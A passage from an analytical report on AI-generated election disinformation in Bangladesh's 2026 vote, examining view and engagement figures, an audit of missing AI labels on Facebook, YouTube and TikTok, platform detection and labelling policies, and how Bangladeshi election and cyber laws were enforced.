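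One profile, in the name of Shipon Islam, posted six of the items and drew 59 per cent of the engagement. Dismislab had earlier ranked Shipon Islam as the third-largest spreader of disinformation in 2025, with 62 items. He did not answer The Daily Star's messages.

On TikTok, by contrast, Awami League supporters seem to have reached a huge audience. The EU Election Observation Mission attributes some 183 million views during the campaign to networks that called for a boycott. Its *Preliminary Statement* (2026), issued two days after the vote, instead gives that number as the total views by election day of TikTok posts with Awami League hashtags. The second description is probably closer to what the observers counted. Posts with the party's hashtags don't necessarily call for a boycott, and some may come from opponents mocking the party.

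Neither description limits the 183 million views to AI content. A supporter's phone video, an old clip of Hasina and an AI video would all have counted if they had the right hashtag. The total is therefore evidence of a large online movement, but not of a large AI operation.

The gap between 11,800 and 183 million is also partly due to the first figure counting engagement and the second counting views. The AI videos that the EU Election Observation Mission collected had about one like, comment or share for every 11 views. At that rate, the 17 Facebook items would have had roughly 130,000 views, and the TikTok total would still be about 1,400 times as large.

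Most of the remaining difference comes from how much each team counted. Bubun and Ayon counted 17 items from ten pages and profiles, each for its first 24 hours. The TikTok figure covers all views before election day of every post under a set of hashtags, including repeat views and views by people abroad, who may not have been eligible to vote.

The observers found that Awami League accounts were active mainly in "echo chambers", where like-minded people talk to each other. Many of the viewers probably supported the party already and had no candidate of their own to vote for, so the 183 million views do not show that many people were persuaded to stay at home.

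### "Hindu genocide" posts from India

When Hasina fell from power in August 2024, she fled to India, which has hosted her ever since. Between that month and January 2026, more than 170,000 accounts on X made more than 700,000 posts alleging a "Hindu genocide" in Bangladesh, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US think tank.

Raqib Naik, who heads the centre, told AFP that more than 90 per cent of this content came from India and the rest from associated Hindu nationalist networks in Britain, the United States and Canada. The caption to AFP's story in Malay Mail, *Coordinated Indian AI disinformation, including ‘Hindu genocide’ claims, threatens Bangladesh elections* (2026), overstates this by attributing 90 per cent of disinformation about Bangladesh to India, when Naik's figure covers only the "Hindu genocide" posts.

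Naik called the disinformation coordinated, but he did not explain in his published remarks how the centre established this. The accounts averaged only about four posts each over a year and a half, which could mean that a small core was very active or that many ordinary users joined in. AFP reported no evidence that India's government organised the posts.

The count is also a poor measure of election disinformation. It starts 16 months before the Election Commission announced the vote, and X was not one of Bangladesh's main platforms for news. Much of the audience was probably in India, where anger about Bangladesh spread to cricket. An Indian club cancelled the contract of the only Bangladeshi player in India's top league after an online outcry by Hindu fundamentalists. The dispute escalated until Bangladesh pulled out of the T20 World Cup in India.

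### How much of it was AI

Nobody has published the share of the 700,000 posts that used AI. By February 2026, AFP's fact-checkers had documented hundreds of AI-generated videos about Bangladesh on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, but not on X. AFP's report does not break the videos down by country of origin.

AFP describes three of the AI videos. In one, Bangladeshis appear to praise Hasina; in another, the one-armed woman tells people not to vote for BNP; and in the third, the Hindu woman talks about exile to India. In Malay Mail, the last two appear under a heading about "coordinated Indian disinformation". But the video of the one-armed woman is weak evidence of Indian involvement, because Uttarbanga Television, a page run from Bangladesh, had posted what is probably the same clip a month earlier.

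The AI video posted from India of a Hindu youth begging for his life is a better example. It had four million views, so some Indian AI content about Bangladesh's Hindus was popular, but that doesn't show how common such content was.

### The attacks behind the exaggeration

The posts exaggerated real violence. According to the EU Election Observation Mission, people attacked members of minorities and their places of worship after the 2024 uprising, and many feared that the election would bring more attacks. The fear was reasonable, since a crowd had killed Dipu Chandra Das only two months before the vote, but it did not come true.

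Police figures from January 2026 list 645 incidents involving minorities during 2025. The police classified 12 per cent, about 77, as sectarian. That share may be too low, because motives are easy to misjudge. A man who seizes a Hindu neighbour's land may want the land, but he may also have chosen that neighbour because he expects nobody to protect a Hindu.

Even if all 645 incidents had been sectarian, the figures would not support a claim of genocide, which under international law requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. Hindus make up almost eight per cent of Bangladesh's population, or more than 13 million people. India's foreign ministry used more careful language, describing a "disturbing pattern of recurring attacks on minorities" by "extremists in Bangladesh", and said it favoured free, fair and inclusive elections.

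False claims of genocide can hurt the people they are supposed to help. A Bangladeshi who has seen several such videos exposed as fakes may dismiss a true report of an attack on a temple as Indian propaganda.

Other false claims directly targeted Hindus inside Bangladesh. The EU Election Observation Mission found more than 100 regional Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters", active in nearly every district and sharing identical content. They spread invented stories about Hindu and Christian men preying on Muslim women and called for "retaliation". In the observers' hand-collected sample of 170 posts, 163 targeted Hindus and almost 95 per cent were hate speech. Some posts published people's private details.

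The observers do not report who ran these groups or how many posts used AI. Facebook did not remove the groups, which were probably more dangerous to Hindus than the posts on X because they organised by district and could reach people living near their targets.

### Domestic or foreign

The Express Tribune (2026) reports that in January Muhammad Yunus, the interim leader, asked the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for help with a "flood of misinformation" from "both foreign media and local sources". Yunus did not say which contributed more.

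The EU Election Observation Mission seems to have considered the problem mainly domestic. It identified 23 cases in which divisive content spread widely within 24 hours, with an average of one million views. It found that the main stories exploited tension between BNP and Jamaat, and that the main spreaders were partisan influencers and deceptive media accounts, "including some from outside Bangladesh". The word "some" suggests a minority, but the observers give no percentage.

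AFP's analysts put more emphasis on India. The two views conflict less if they concern different material. Claims about the persecution of Hindus came largely from India, at least on X, while most of the well-documented AI videos about parties and candidates seem to have come from Bangladesh. The Gaibandha operator and the administrators of Uttarbanga Television were all in Bangladesh. But investigators have located few of the other page owners, so these cases may not be typical.

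Knowing where an account is run from would not show who is behind it either. Elias Hossain, the influencer who urged on the December mobs, is a Bangladeshi in the United States. An account in Kolkata could belong to an Indian nationalist or to an Awami League supporter who left Bangladesh after the uprising.

Politics makes India's role even harder to judge. The EU observers found that Jamaat and NCP supporters portrayed BNP as a pro-India party, while Bubun and Ayon found pro-BNP posts suggesting that Jamaat had secret ties to India. Build Up, which monitored Facebook, TikTok and X in the first half of February, found that claims about Indian influence recurred at key moments in the election. Supporters on both sides therefore had a reason to blame India for disinformation, whether or not they had evidence.

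A few months later, Bangladeshis spread similar claims about India. The Bharatiya Janata Party, India's ruling Hindu nationalist party, won the 2026 state election in West Bengal, and Indian news outlets reported attacks on Muslims in some areas. Dismislab's *Bangladesh Misinformation Trends* (2026) reports that Bangladeshi users then spread false claims of evictions and demolished mosques there. Most of the claims used old photos and videos, including some from Nepal, Yemen and Indonesia.

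## Missing AI labels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

In January 2026 Facebook, YouTube and TikTok all required people to disclose realistic AI videos. Abrar and Islam's audit for Dismislab, published on 31 January, twelve days before the vote, is the best evidence of how often people in Bangladesh ignored this rule.

Through daily monitoring, Dismislab found 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI videos. The researchers collected every video these accounts posted from 1 to 15 January, kept the ones made with AI and checked whether each had an AI label. They did the same for the YouTube channels and TikTok accounts linked to those pages.

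| Platform | Accounts | AI videos | Without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 21 | 576 | about 346 (60%) |
| YouTube | 7 | 181 | 171 (94.48%) |
| TikTok | 2 | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Total | 30 | 807 | about 567 (70%) |

The audit counted 807 uploads, but many of the same clips appeared on more than one platform, so it is not evidence of 807 separate fakes. Counting uploads makes sense for studying labels because each copy gives the uploader and the platform a new chance to add one. Some of the videos may not have been about the election. The researchers sorted them into election campaigning, general political promotion and other types, but did not publish the size of each group.

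The 70 per cent figure comes from accounts that Dismislab chose because they posted a lot of AI video, so it may not apply to AI videos in general. The differences between platforms are even less certain, because two uploaders who never labelled their videos could account for the whole TikTok result.

The audit could also have missed some unlabelled AI videos, because a convincing one with no label may have passed as real footage. The true unlabelled share would then be higher. On YouTube, the audit could instead have overstated that share. At the time, YouTube showed its labels only on phones and tablets, usually inside a description that viewers had to expand. Abrar and Islam do not say which device they used, and a researcher working on a computer could have overlooked some labels.

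### Where AI labels come from

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok rely mostly on uploaders to label AI-generated videos. All three offer a setting that adds a label and takes only a few seconds to use, but someone whose video works only if viewers think the speaker is real has a good reason to leave the setting off.

Platforms can label AI content without the uploader's help by reading hidden marks such as a file's C2PA record. But not every AI tool attaches this record, and people can easily remove it before posting. Someone who joins several eight-second clips in an editing program may also remove it by accident.

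A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture itself, so it is harder to remove, but it helps only if the platform's software checks for it. The SynthID marks that Dismislab detected in Uttarbanga Television's videos had survived posting on Facebook.

In any case, Meta was not using such marks to label video. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a ruling by the body that Meta created to review its content decisions, found that Meta could automatically label only still images and relied on uploaders to disclose AI-generated video and audio. The March 2026 ruling describes this as current practice, so it very probably applied in January too.

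If so, uploaders themselves must have added most of the labels on the roughly 230 labelled Facebook videos. Meta may automatically label videos made with its own AI tools, but most of the clips that researchers have traced seem to have been made with Google's. This would explain why Abrar and Islam found labelled and unlabelled AI videos on the same page, as the person posting would have used the setting one day and not the next. It also suggests that some page owners were careless rather than determined to deceive, although the audit provides no way to tell.

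Platforms can also use software that checks a video's picture and sound for signs of AI. This can work when the uploader doesn't disclose the use of AI and the metadata is gone, but it can miss good fakes and wrongly flag real footage. TikTok had promised to use several methods. Goldman (2024) reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials* that the company would start labelling AI content that users uploaded. Content Credentials are C2PA records. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* adds that the company finds AI content through its own technology, keyword searches, user reports and alerts from fact-checkers. None of these methods labelled any of the 50 videos in the audit. The clips may have lost their metadata before they reached TikTok, or TikTok's systems may have failed to read it.

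The YouTube result is harder to excuse if Veo 3 made many of the clips, because Google owns both YouTube and Veo. But YouTube's automatic disclosure covered Shorts and posts made with YouTube's own AI tools, so anyone who made a clip elsewhere, even with another Google product, had to disclose it when uploading. Nobody has published how many of the 181 YouTube videos carried Google's watermark.

### Why Meta's stronger label rarely appears

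Meta has a more prominent "High Risk AI" label for content that could seriously deceive the public about something important. The one-armed woman's accusation against BNP leaders, posted a month before the election, seems a reasonable candidate. Abrar and Islam mention no case in which Meta applied this label and describe its role during the campaign as limited.

Only Meta's in-house policy staff can add the label, and only after someone refers the post to them. The Oversight Board case shows how a popular video can fail to reach them. In June 2025 a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but Meta's automated systems did not send it for human review. Other software put it in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it because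 Meta flags more material than they can check.

Meta's staff examined the video only after the Board took up the case, and by then they thought it was too late for a label to matter. The Board disagreed and said Meta should have applied one. When the Board asked about the people running the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, which removed the page. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

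Like the Haifa page, Uttarbanga Television had a broadcaster's name and a six-figure following, and posted AI video about an urgent public matter. The Haifa case shows that Meta can find evidence of abuse by looking at who runs such a page, which may be more useful than judging each clip. But the Haifa administrators had broken rules on identity and fake engagement, and there is no comparable evidence about Uttarbanga Television's administrators.

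Penalties for leaving off the ordinary label were also unlikely. Meta told the Board that it imposed them only after repeated failures and only when someone referred the case to its staff. The 21 Facebook accounts in the audit posted an average of about 16 unlabelled AI videos each in 15 days. That looks like repeated failure, but the audit mentions no penalties.

### Labels missing from Facebook Lite

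Many users could not see the labels that existed. Abrar and Islam found that Facebook's "AI info" label appeared in the main mobile app but not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app for cheap phones and slow connections. If this held for every video in the audit, someone using Facebook Lite would have seen no labels on any of the 576 Facebook clips. Across all three platforms, the unlabelled share for that person would rise from 70 to about 99 per cent.

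People with older phones or expensive data are the most likely to use Lite, and they may also have less experience of AI video. The gap may therefore be worse than its size suggests, although the audit does not include the number of Lite users in Bangladesh. Rural Bangladeshis are less likely to be online, so the poorest voters may have seen neither the videos nor the labels.

Abrar and Islam cite an investigation in which Mozilla and AI Forensics found that TikTok Lite lacked labels for AI-generated content and misinformation, among other protections. The investigation was not about the Bangladeshi election, but it suggests that Facebook is not the only company to leave safety features out of its lighter app.

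A label built into the picture would avoid this problem, because it would appear on any device and stay with the video when someone reposted it. India's election authorities set a similar rule before the state election in Bihar, requiring political parties to put a notice covering at least 10 per cent of the frame on AI-generated material. A dishonest uploader could still crop out the label or never add it, but Facebook Lite users would at least see the labels that honest uploaders added.

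### The rules in January 2026 and what has changed

Meta's *Misinformation* policy requires users to disclose "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered". This rule covers ordinary posts, and advertisements have separate rules. Meta's examples of content that needs a label include a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market. The clip of the invented old labourer who promised to vote for BNP was also set in an outdoor market, and it had no label.

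The rule did not require people to label still images, so whoever posted the AI picture of Shadik Kayem having tea with the suspect in Osman Hadi's shooting broke no disclosure rule. Meta's systems might have labelled the picture anyway if the file still contained the right metadata. Some posts should be removed rather than labelled. Meta's policy calls for removing false claims about whether a candidate is running, which should have covered the recut news video announcing that Rumeen Farhana had withdrawn, whether or not its maker used AI.

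YouTube's rule was broader in one respect, because it applied to any realistic scene that never happened. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* required disclosure of material "meaningfully altered or synthetically generated when it seems realistic", which clearly included invented voters. For elections and other sensitive subjects, YouTube said a more prominent label in the video player "may also appear". Under the published rule, YouTube decided whether to add this label, although Abrar and Islam write that uploaders must add it themselves.

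TikTok (2023) had the simplest rule, which required users to label AI content containing "realistic images, audio or video". Unlike Meta's rule, it covered still images. The company repeated the requirement to label realistic AI content when it launched its Bangladeshi election service in late January.

YouTube changed how it labels AI content in May 2026, three months after the vote. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), the company announced that labels on realistic AI content would appear directly below long videos and on top of short ones. YouTube also began adding labels automatically when its software detected significant use of realistic AI that the uploader had not disclosed.

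These changes address two of the failures in the audit, but they leave a loophole for dishonest uploaders. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, uploaders can usually remove an automatic label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. They cannot remove it if the file contains C2PA metadata, they made the clip with YouTube's own tools, or YouTube's staff added the label by hand. This lets honest filmmakers correct a mistaken label, but someone who strips out the metadata and lies about the video may also be able to remove the label, at least until a person at YouTube checks it.

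Meta took longer to respond. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Oversight Board co-chair Mansour, describes the company's formal reply of 8 May to the Board's seven recommendations. Meta refused to write a separate set of rules for AI content. It was still considering whether to use its high-risk labels more often and whether to explain its penalties for undisclosed AI content. It said it had partly carried out three other recommendations, on better detection and records of origin. Mansour complained that Meta had spent more than two years assessing some earlier proposals.

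On 2 December 2026, Meta announced a much tougher approach. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Facebook and Instagram will limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a label. Uploaders can restore its reach by disclosing that they used AI or by successfully challenging the decision. Accounts that repeatedly fail to label such content will no longer appear in recommendations to new people. The labeling requirement now also covers realistic images.

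Such a rule could have made a difference to Uttarbanga Television, whose most popular video must have reached most of its viewers through shares and recommendations. It would also have given the page's operators a reason to disclose their use of AI, because they could have lost viewers if they didn't. But Meta can limit only what it detects, and its inability to detect AI video was a large part of the problem in January. It is too early to tell whether detection has improved enough for the new rule to work.

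### How the companies prepared

TikTok made the most visible preparations. Dhaka Tribune's *TikTok pledges full support to EC to combat election misinformation* reports that nine TikTok representatives attended a meeting with the Election Commission in October 2025. Afterwards, Ferdous Muttakim, TikTok's head of public policy for South Asia, said the company wanted to assure the Commission that nobody would use TikTok for election misinformation or manipulation. No platform could guarantee this, and the audit found unlabelled political AI videos on TikTok three months later.

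TikTok launched an Election Centre inside its app on 27 January 2026, five days after official campaigning began. It offered voting information, advice on spotting misinformation and links to the Commission's websites. TBS Graduates' *TikTok launches in-app Election Centre ahead of Bangladesh polls*, which relays the company's press release, also mentions a special taskforce for the Bangladeshi election. DigiBanglaTech's *TikTok Launch In-App ‘Election Center’ in Bangladesh* (2026) notes that the Commission had not yet officially commented on its partnership with TikTok, but the EU Election Observation Mission later confirmed that a formal agreement existed.

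TikTok was the only platform with such an agreement. The observers found that Google offered no support specific to Bangladesh and had no partnership with the country's fact-checkers. They considered Meta's shortcomings the most serious because it has so many Bangladeshi users. Meta had no election centre, worked with only three fact-checking organisations and otherwise only responded to official takedown requests.

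TikTok had an election centre for the last two weeks of the campaign, but such centres do not label videos. A voter could learn there where to vote and then watch an unlabelled AI video of a police officer predicting a Jamaat landslide. Fact-checkers could have done more, because outside the United States a "false" or "altered" rating from one of Meta's fact-checking partners can reduce a post's distribution. An AI label did not do that. Meta had three such partners for Bangladesh, about one for every 24 million users there.

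The interim government gave a more hopeful account of Meta's preparations. Its envoy Lutfey Siddiqi met senior Meta officials in Davos. BSS's *Bangladesh engages Meta to counter election-time disinformation* (2026) quotes Siddiqi as saying that Meta was coordinating its election tools with the Commission. Workshops on these tools had taken place or were nearly finished. UNB's *Bangladesh, Meta to coordinate to curb election misinformation* reports that he also said Meta wanted to communicate in real time during the election and would help shut down provocative pages in serious cases.

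Siddiqi spoke on 27 January, 16 days before the vote. Neither article includes a statement from Meta or mentions AI labels. The government and the EU observers may both be right, since Meta could have been talking to officials about emergencies while doing little about the ordinary campaign clips that made up most of the AI material.

Of the three companies, only Meta offered a public tool for examining political advertisements in Bangladesh, but its software did not always recognise them. In *Undetected political ads slip through Meta’s system as Bangladesh heads for elections*, Abrar examined 502 promotional items from 7 to 12 December 2025 that named parties or their leaders. Meta had failed to classify at least 41 as political, and 32 of these directly promoted parties or politicians without naming who paid. One that should have been easy to classify said the NCP's symbol would win "from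 villages to city lanes".

Forty-one out of 502 is about 8 per cent, so the system seems to have handled most of the advertisements acceptably. That is far better than the labelling of AI videos, but the tasks differ because Meta's software can search an advertisement's submitted text for party names, whereas the words of an invented voter are spoken in a video. The EU observers also found that automated systems struggled with the mixture of Bengali, English and slang in many deceptive posts.

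Meta, YouTube and TikTok have given little public explanation for the missing labels. Abrar and Islam's audit includes no comment from any of them. Meta's reply to the Oversight Board comes closest to a response on labels, but it concerned the Haifa video, not Bangladesh.

### Whether labels would have helped

A label shows viewers that a clip is AI-generated, which the makers of these clips usually did not disclose. Some of the people who blessed the village woman or thanked the old labourer would probably have reacted differently if they had known that neither existed. The case for requiring labels rests on viewers' right to know when the person on screen is invented, regardless of how many would change their minds.

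But the audit measured only how many videos had labels, not whether labels changed what people believed or shared. The effect is probably modest. A viewer could take "AI info" to mean that someone had used AI to improve the lighting or add subtitles, not that the speaker was invented. "This person does not exist" would be much clearer, but a Jamaat supporter who learns that a clip about extortion by BNP is artificial may still believe the accusation and share it.

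Meta's own labels did little to limit a video's spread, because they did not lower its ranking in the feed or remove it from recommendations. Meta could show a warning before someone shared a video with a high-risk label, which might have stopped a few people. Some members of the Oversight Board thought that labelling a video without reducing its reach was not enough during a crisis. However, reducing the reach of labelled videos would also have affected the old labourer's harmless summary of BNP's promises, even with an accurate label.

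Labelling only some AI videos could make the unlabelled ones more convincing than if Facebook had labelled none, because viewers who learn that Facebook labels AI videos may assume that a video without a label is real. In the audit, 60 per cent of the AI videos on Facebook had no label, even in the main app.

The Oversight Board argues that unlabelled manipulated media can also erode trust in everything else on a platform, which lets people dismiss real recordings as fake, a problem known as the liar's dividend. During protests in Iran and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, the Board saw people claim that genuine material was fabricated. These cases support the argument but do not show how much of the distrust came from missing labels. Wrong labels could do similar damage. If YouTube's software labelled a real video of a BNP activist demanding money as AI-generated,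 the activist could cite the label to claim the video was fake.

Meta may already hold data that could help show whether labels discourage sharing. Labelled videos carried a visible notice in the main Facebook app but not in Facebook Lite, so Meta could compare how often users of each app shared the same video. The two groups differ in income, phones and probably politics, so Meta would also need to compare how often they shared unlabelled AI videos. If Lite users' sharing rate, relative to that of main-app users, was higher for labelled videos than for unlabelled ones, that would be evidence that the label had discouraged sharing.

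## The ban on deceptive AI content and how it was enforced

Bangladesh had its own rules on AI content in addition to the platforms' labelling policies. By mid-November 2025, three months before the vote, the main election law and the campaign code banned deceptive AI content, and a separate cyber law set out how officials could get posts removed.

### The election law, the campaign code and the cyber ordinance

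The broadest ban is in Article 73A of the Representation of the People Order (RPO), the main election law. There was no sitting parliament, so the interim government amended the RPO by ordinance, a law that takes effect without a parliamentary vote. Bonik Barta's *Election spending capped at BDT 10 per voter* reports that the law ministry gazetted the amendments on 3 November.

According to the EU Election Observation Mission, Article 73A prohibits creating, sharing or promoting false or misleading content, with or without AI, to harm a candidate, influence the result or damage the integrity of the election. It also prohibits using bots and fake accounts to spread disinformation. Anyone who breaks it commits a "corrupt practice", a category of election offence.

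A week later the Election Commission published its Code of Conduct for Political Parties and Candidates. Abrar and Islam reproduce the two most relevant clauses. Clause 16(b) forbids using AI with "dishonest intent" in anything related to the election. Clause 16(g) covers false, misleading, biased, hateful, obscene, indecent or defamatory content, however it was made, if the aim is to mislead voters or damage someone's reputation. Nearly all campaign material is biased, so only the requirement of a harmful aim keeps the clause from covering ordinary leaflets.

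A candidate who breaks the Code faces up to six months in prison and a fine of up to 150,000 taka (about $1,200), according to BSS's *EC issues electoral code of conduct banning posters, drones in campaign* (2025). A party faces the same maximum fine. The Commission can also cancel a candidacy. It may open an investigation based on any record or written report, but before it disqualifies a candidate, it must be satisfied that the candidate, the candidate's agent or someone acting on the candidate's instructions or with the candidate's consent committed the violation.

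The Cyber Security Ordinance 2025 put the new National Cyber Security Agency in charge of standardising requests to remove content, which the Bangladesh Telecommunication Regulatory Commission (BTRC) or the government's information technology division then sends to the platforms. Officials must get a tribunal's permission within three days of a removal, and the content must go back up if the tribunal refuses. The government must also publish information about what it has had blocked or removed.

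These protections are useful on paper, but the EU Election Observation Mission found that officials were not following them. The ordinance also doesn't require anyone to tell the person who posted the content that officials asked for its removal, and it gives that person no procedure for appealing.

### Whether AI campaigning was illegal

Published accounts seem to differ on whether the law allowed AI in the campaign at all. Abrar and Islam write that the law did not prohibit it. Prothom Alo calls the AI clips "prohibited campaigning", and the EU observers write that people used AI to imitate grassroots support "although prohibited by law".

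All three are right, because the rules ban deception, not AI itself. A candidate could use AI to translate a manifesto or draw a cartoon rickshaw without breaking any clause, but using it to make a false accusation look like a victim's testimony probably broke one. Abrar and Islam list the clauses under a heading about violations of Bangladeshi law. Two months before the Code was published, the Daily Ittefaq's *EC bans AI misuse, social media abuse, posters, drones* (2025) also described it as a ban on the "misuse" of AI.

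How clause 16(b) applies therefore depends largely on what "dishonest intent" means. Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, the Commission's public relations director, told Abrar and Islam that it consists mainly of spreading false information. His reading would make the clause easier to enforce, because falsehood is easier to prove than intent. It could also cover people who did nothing dishonest, such as a Jamaat supporter who shared a clip of an invented police officer believing the officer was real.

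The clip of the old labourer is a difficult case under either reading, because the man is AI-generated but what he says about BNP's welfare cards is broadly accurate. If the maker wanted viewers to believe that a real labourer had chosen BNP, the clip was deliberately misleading. No Bangladeshi rule required the maker to label the man as AI-generated, but a label would have been a good defence.

Clause 16(g) applies to parties, candidates and people acting on a candidate's behalf. Clause 16(b) doesn't specify whom it covers, but it belongs to a Code written for parties and candidates, and the penalties BSS lists are for them. Article 73A is part of the general election law, and the EU observers mention no limit on whom it covers in their summary. Prothom Alo attributes to the RPO a ban that covers only the groups named in clause 16(g), but the newspaper's wording closely follows that clause,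 so it may have been describing the Code.

### The one-armed woman's video under these rules

Uttarbanga Television posted its video of the invented one-armed woman on 10 January 2026, twelve days before official campaigning began. The page's operators deny any political ties, and nobody has shown that a party or candidate asked them for the video.

This makes the Code hard to use against them. The video is false, and its maker very likely meant to mislead voters. But clause 16(g) requires a link to a party or candidate, and the woman in the video does not even name a candidate. The Commission could not cancel anyone's candidacy over the video without evidence that the candidate had agreed to it.

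Clause 16(b) covers any matter related to the election, not only activity during the official campaign period. Prothom Alo adds that nobody was allowed to ask for votes for a symbol before 22 January, a rule that would apply even if the woman were real. However, Md Abdul Alim, the former election reform commissioner, told the newspaper that the law does not clearly state whether people may campaign online before candidates receive their symbols. He thought the Commission could act anyway.

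Article 73A fits the video much better. The woman's story was false, accused a party's leaders of a crime, and ended with a voting recommendation a month before the election. Whoever made the video very probably broke Article 73A, whether or not a party was involved, unless the article contains a limit that the EU observers didn't mention.

The Electoral Enquiry and Adjudication Committees, which can hold summary trials, are responsible for enforcing Article 73A. The EU Election Observation Mission received many reports of committees responding promptly to complaints, but found that the committees lacked the technical means to deal with digital violations. Facebook did not show the names of the page's seven administrators, so a committee would have needed help from Meta or police investigators to learn whom to summon.

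Removing the video would have been simpler than punishing its maker, but the cyber ordinance allows removal only for threats to national integrity, security or public order. An invented story about a bribe for a disability card does not obviously threaten any of these. The clip of the invented soldier asking for votes would have fit the ordinance more easily, since it could have made people doubt the army's neutrality just before soldiers guarded the polls.

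### Whether the authorities had "yet to act"

By 19 January, officials had taken several steps, but none involved punishing anyone. The headline of Prothom Alo's report that day stated that the authorities had yet to act.

On 12 December, the day after announcing the election schedule, Chief Election Commissioner A M M Nasir Uddin said on television that AI-made misinformation was increasing and that the authorities would take legal action against it. On 23 December the Commission discussed the problem with returning officers and local administrators. According to Prothom Alo, no effective measures followed. Jamaat's media chief said in January that the party had raised AI attacks at several meetings with the Commission.

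When the newspaper asked the interim leader's press office about the clips, the office said they were the information technology ministry's responsibility. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who ran the ministry, said on 18 January that it had opened four email addresses and a telephone hotline for complaints and was processing the reports. He did not say how many people had complained or what had happened to their complaints.

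The Commission also had its own monitors. The Commonwealth Observer Group's *Bangladesh Parliamentary Elections and Referendum* (2026) describes a media monitoring and cybersecurity unit that the Commission set up in response to online misinformation. The EU observers describe a "Law and Order cell" that watched for harmful content in the capital, with similar teams in the districts. The unit and the cell may be the same operation. Neither mission reports how many AI videos the monitors found.

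The busiest route for complaints was outside the Commission. DigiBanglaTech's *NCA Flags Election Misinformation as Platforms Take Down 29% of Reported Content* (2026) reports that Shish Haider Chowdhury, the top civil servant in the information technology division, explained the process at a press conference on 27 January. Staff checked a suspicious post and sent a report to the National Cyber Security Agency. The agency passed the report to the BTRC, which reported the post to the platform. The agency had 21 people working on this around the clock, and three intelligence and police agencies ran their own monitoring teams.

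Chowdhury gave the example of an AI video that had circulated on Facebook the night before, in which Muhammad Yunus, the interim leader, appeared to announce that there would be no voting. Officials spotted it immediately and reported it, and Chowdhury thought it would very likely be gone that day. The army-uniform video, by comparison, was still online four days after the army publicly warned about AI content. The fake announcement was a much simpler case, because it could have kept people from voting and anyone could check it against the official schedule.

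Chowdhury was describing the previous month's work, so the reporting of posts had started by late December. Prothom Alo's headline was therefore too strong if "act" includes asking Facebook to remove content. The article's narrower statement, that nobody had reported action against any person, is consistent with the other evidence. On 22 January, DigiBanglaTech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot* (2026) also found no strict enforcement of the ban.

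The election did not visibly change this. The EU Election Observation Mission reported in April that the Commission had enforced its campaign rules inconsistently, and the mission's discussion of Article 73A includes no case of anyone being punished. None of these accounts mentions a fine, an arrest or a disqualification over an AI campaign video. A local committee could have fined someone without attracting national attention, but a disqualification would have been major news. Even one well-publicised fine might have worried other page owners.

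This was partly because the authorities had divided the work badly. The Commission and its committees could punish people but had little ability to trace them. The officials who watched Facebook all night were mainly trying to get posts removed. Tanvir Hasan Joha, a cybersecurity analyst, told DigiBanglaTech that the government should sign legal agreements with Facebook and YouTube requiring them to identify people who spread disinformation. He said no one had started on this.

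### What the 29 per cent figure means

Chowdhury said platforms had taken down around 29 per cent of the content reported to them over the previous month. His remarks are the only source for this figure. The ordinance required the government to publish information about removals, which would have let outsiders check the figure, but the EU observers found that the government published nothing about takedown requests during the campaign.

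The 29 per cent figure is probably not exaggerated, since an official trying to impress reporters would have chosen a higher one, but it is hard to interpret. Chowdhury gave no total, so the platforms may have removed a few dozen posts or several thousand. The figure also covered all kinds of harmful content, including rumours and hate speech, so the removal rate for AI videos could have been much higher or lower. He also said several agencies often reported the same post. If officials counted each report separately, a few widely reported posts could have changed the percentage considerably.

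The removal rate may have been low for reasons other than negligence by the platforms. Chowdhury explained that they judge reports by their own community standards, and a video can break Bangladeshi election law without breaking those. Meta usually labelled undisclosed AI videos rather than removing them. Some of the rejected reports may also have been about posts that officials merely disliked. Without a list of requests, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how often each of these happened.

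### The case for restraint

Bangladeshis have good reason to be wary of laws against online falsehoods. The Awami League government passed the Digital Security Act in 2018 and used it repeatedly to suppress dissent, as Prothom Alo's *10 years’ imprisonment for spreading rumours, disinformation* recounts. The interim government's Cyber Security Ordinance was an improvement, but the EU observers thought its definitions of prohibited speech were still vague enough for officials to misuse. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* criticised the interim government for consulting irregularly on its digital laws and enacting them only weeks after cabinet approval.

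An arrest two months after the election shows how this can go wrong. On 17 April police detained A.M. Hasan Nasim at his home in Dhaka for posting a cartoon. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh 4 arrested for insulting government* (2026) cites media reports that the cartoon showed a government lawmaker and quoted a joke he had made in parliament. A ruling-party activist had complained. Police brought the case under a section of the cyber ordinance about online blackmail, and Nasim spent four days in custody before getting bail.

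The cartoon had deceived nobody, yet one complaint from a BNP activist was enough to put the cartoonist in jail. The makers of campaign videos with a million views seem to have faced no consequences. An agreement of the kind Joha wanted, with Facebook handing over the names of people who spread disinformation, could help the police find the operators of Uttarbanga Television, but it could also help them find other cartoonists to arrest.

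Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right proposed a narrower approach, a "harm threshold" that would limit action to content that incites violence or undermines the election. His warning that a blanket ban would hurt poorer candidates is fair, because an eight-second AI clip may be the only video they can afford, while richer candidates can hire actors and a camera crew.

The threshold works well for the clearest cases, covering the fake announcement by Yunus but not the clip of NCP candidates dancing in their lungis. The clip of the one-armed woman is much harder to classify. She does not call for violence, and one false story about a bribe hardly undermines a national election, although dozens of similar clips might. Officials would have to decide such cases one at a time, and a government could stretch the phrase "undermining the election" to cover its critics.

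### Compulsory disclosure and the Indian example

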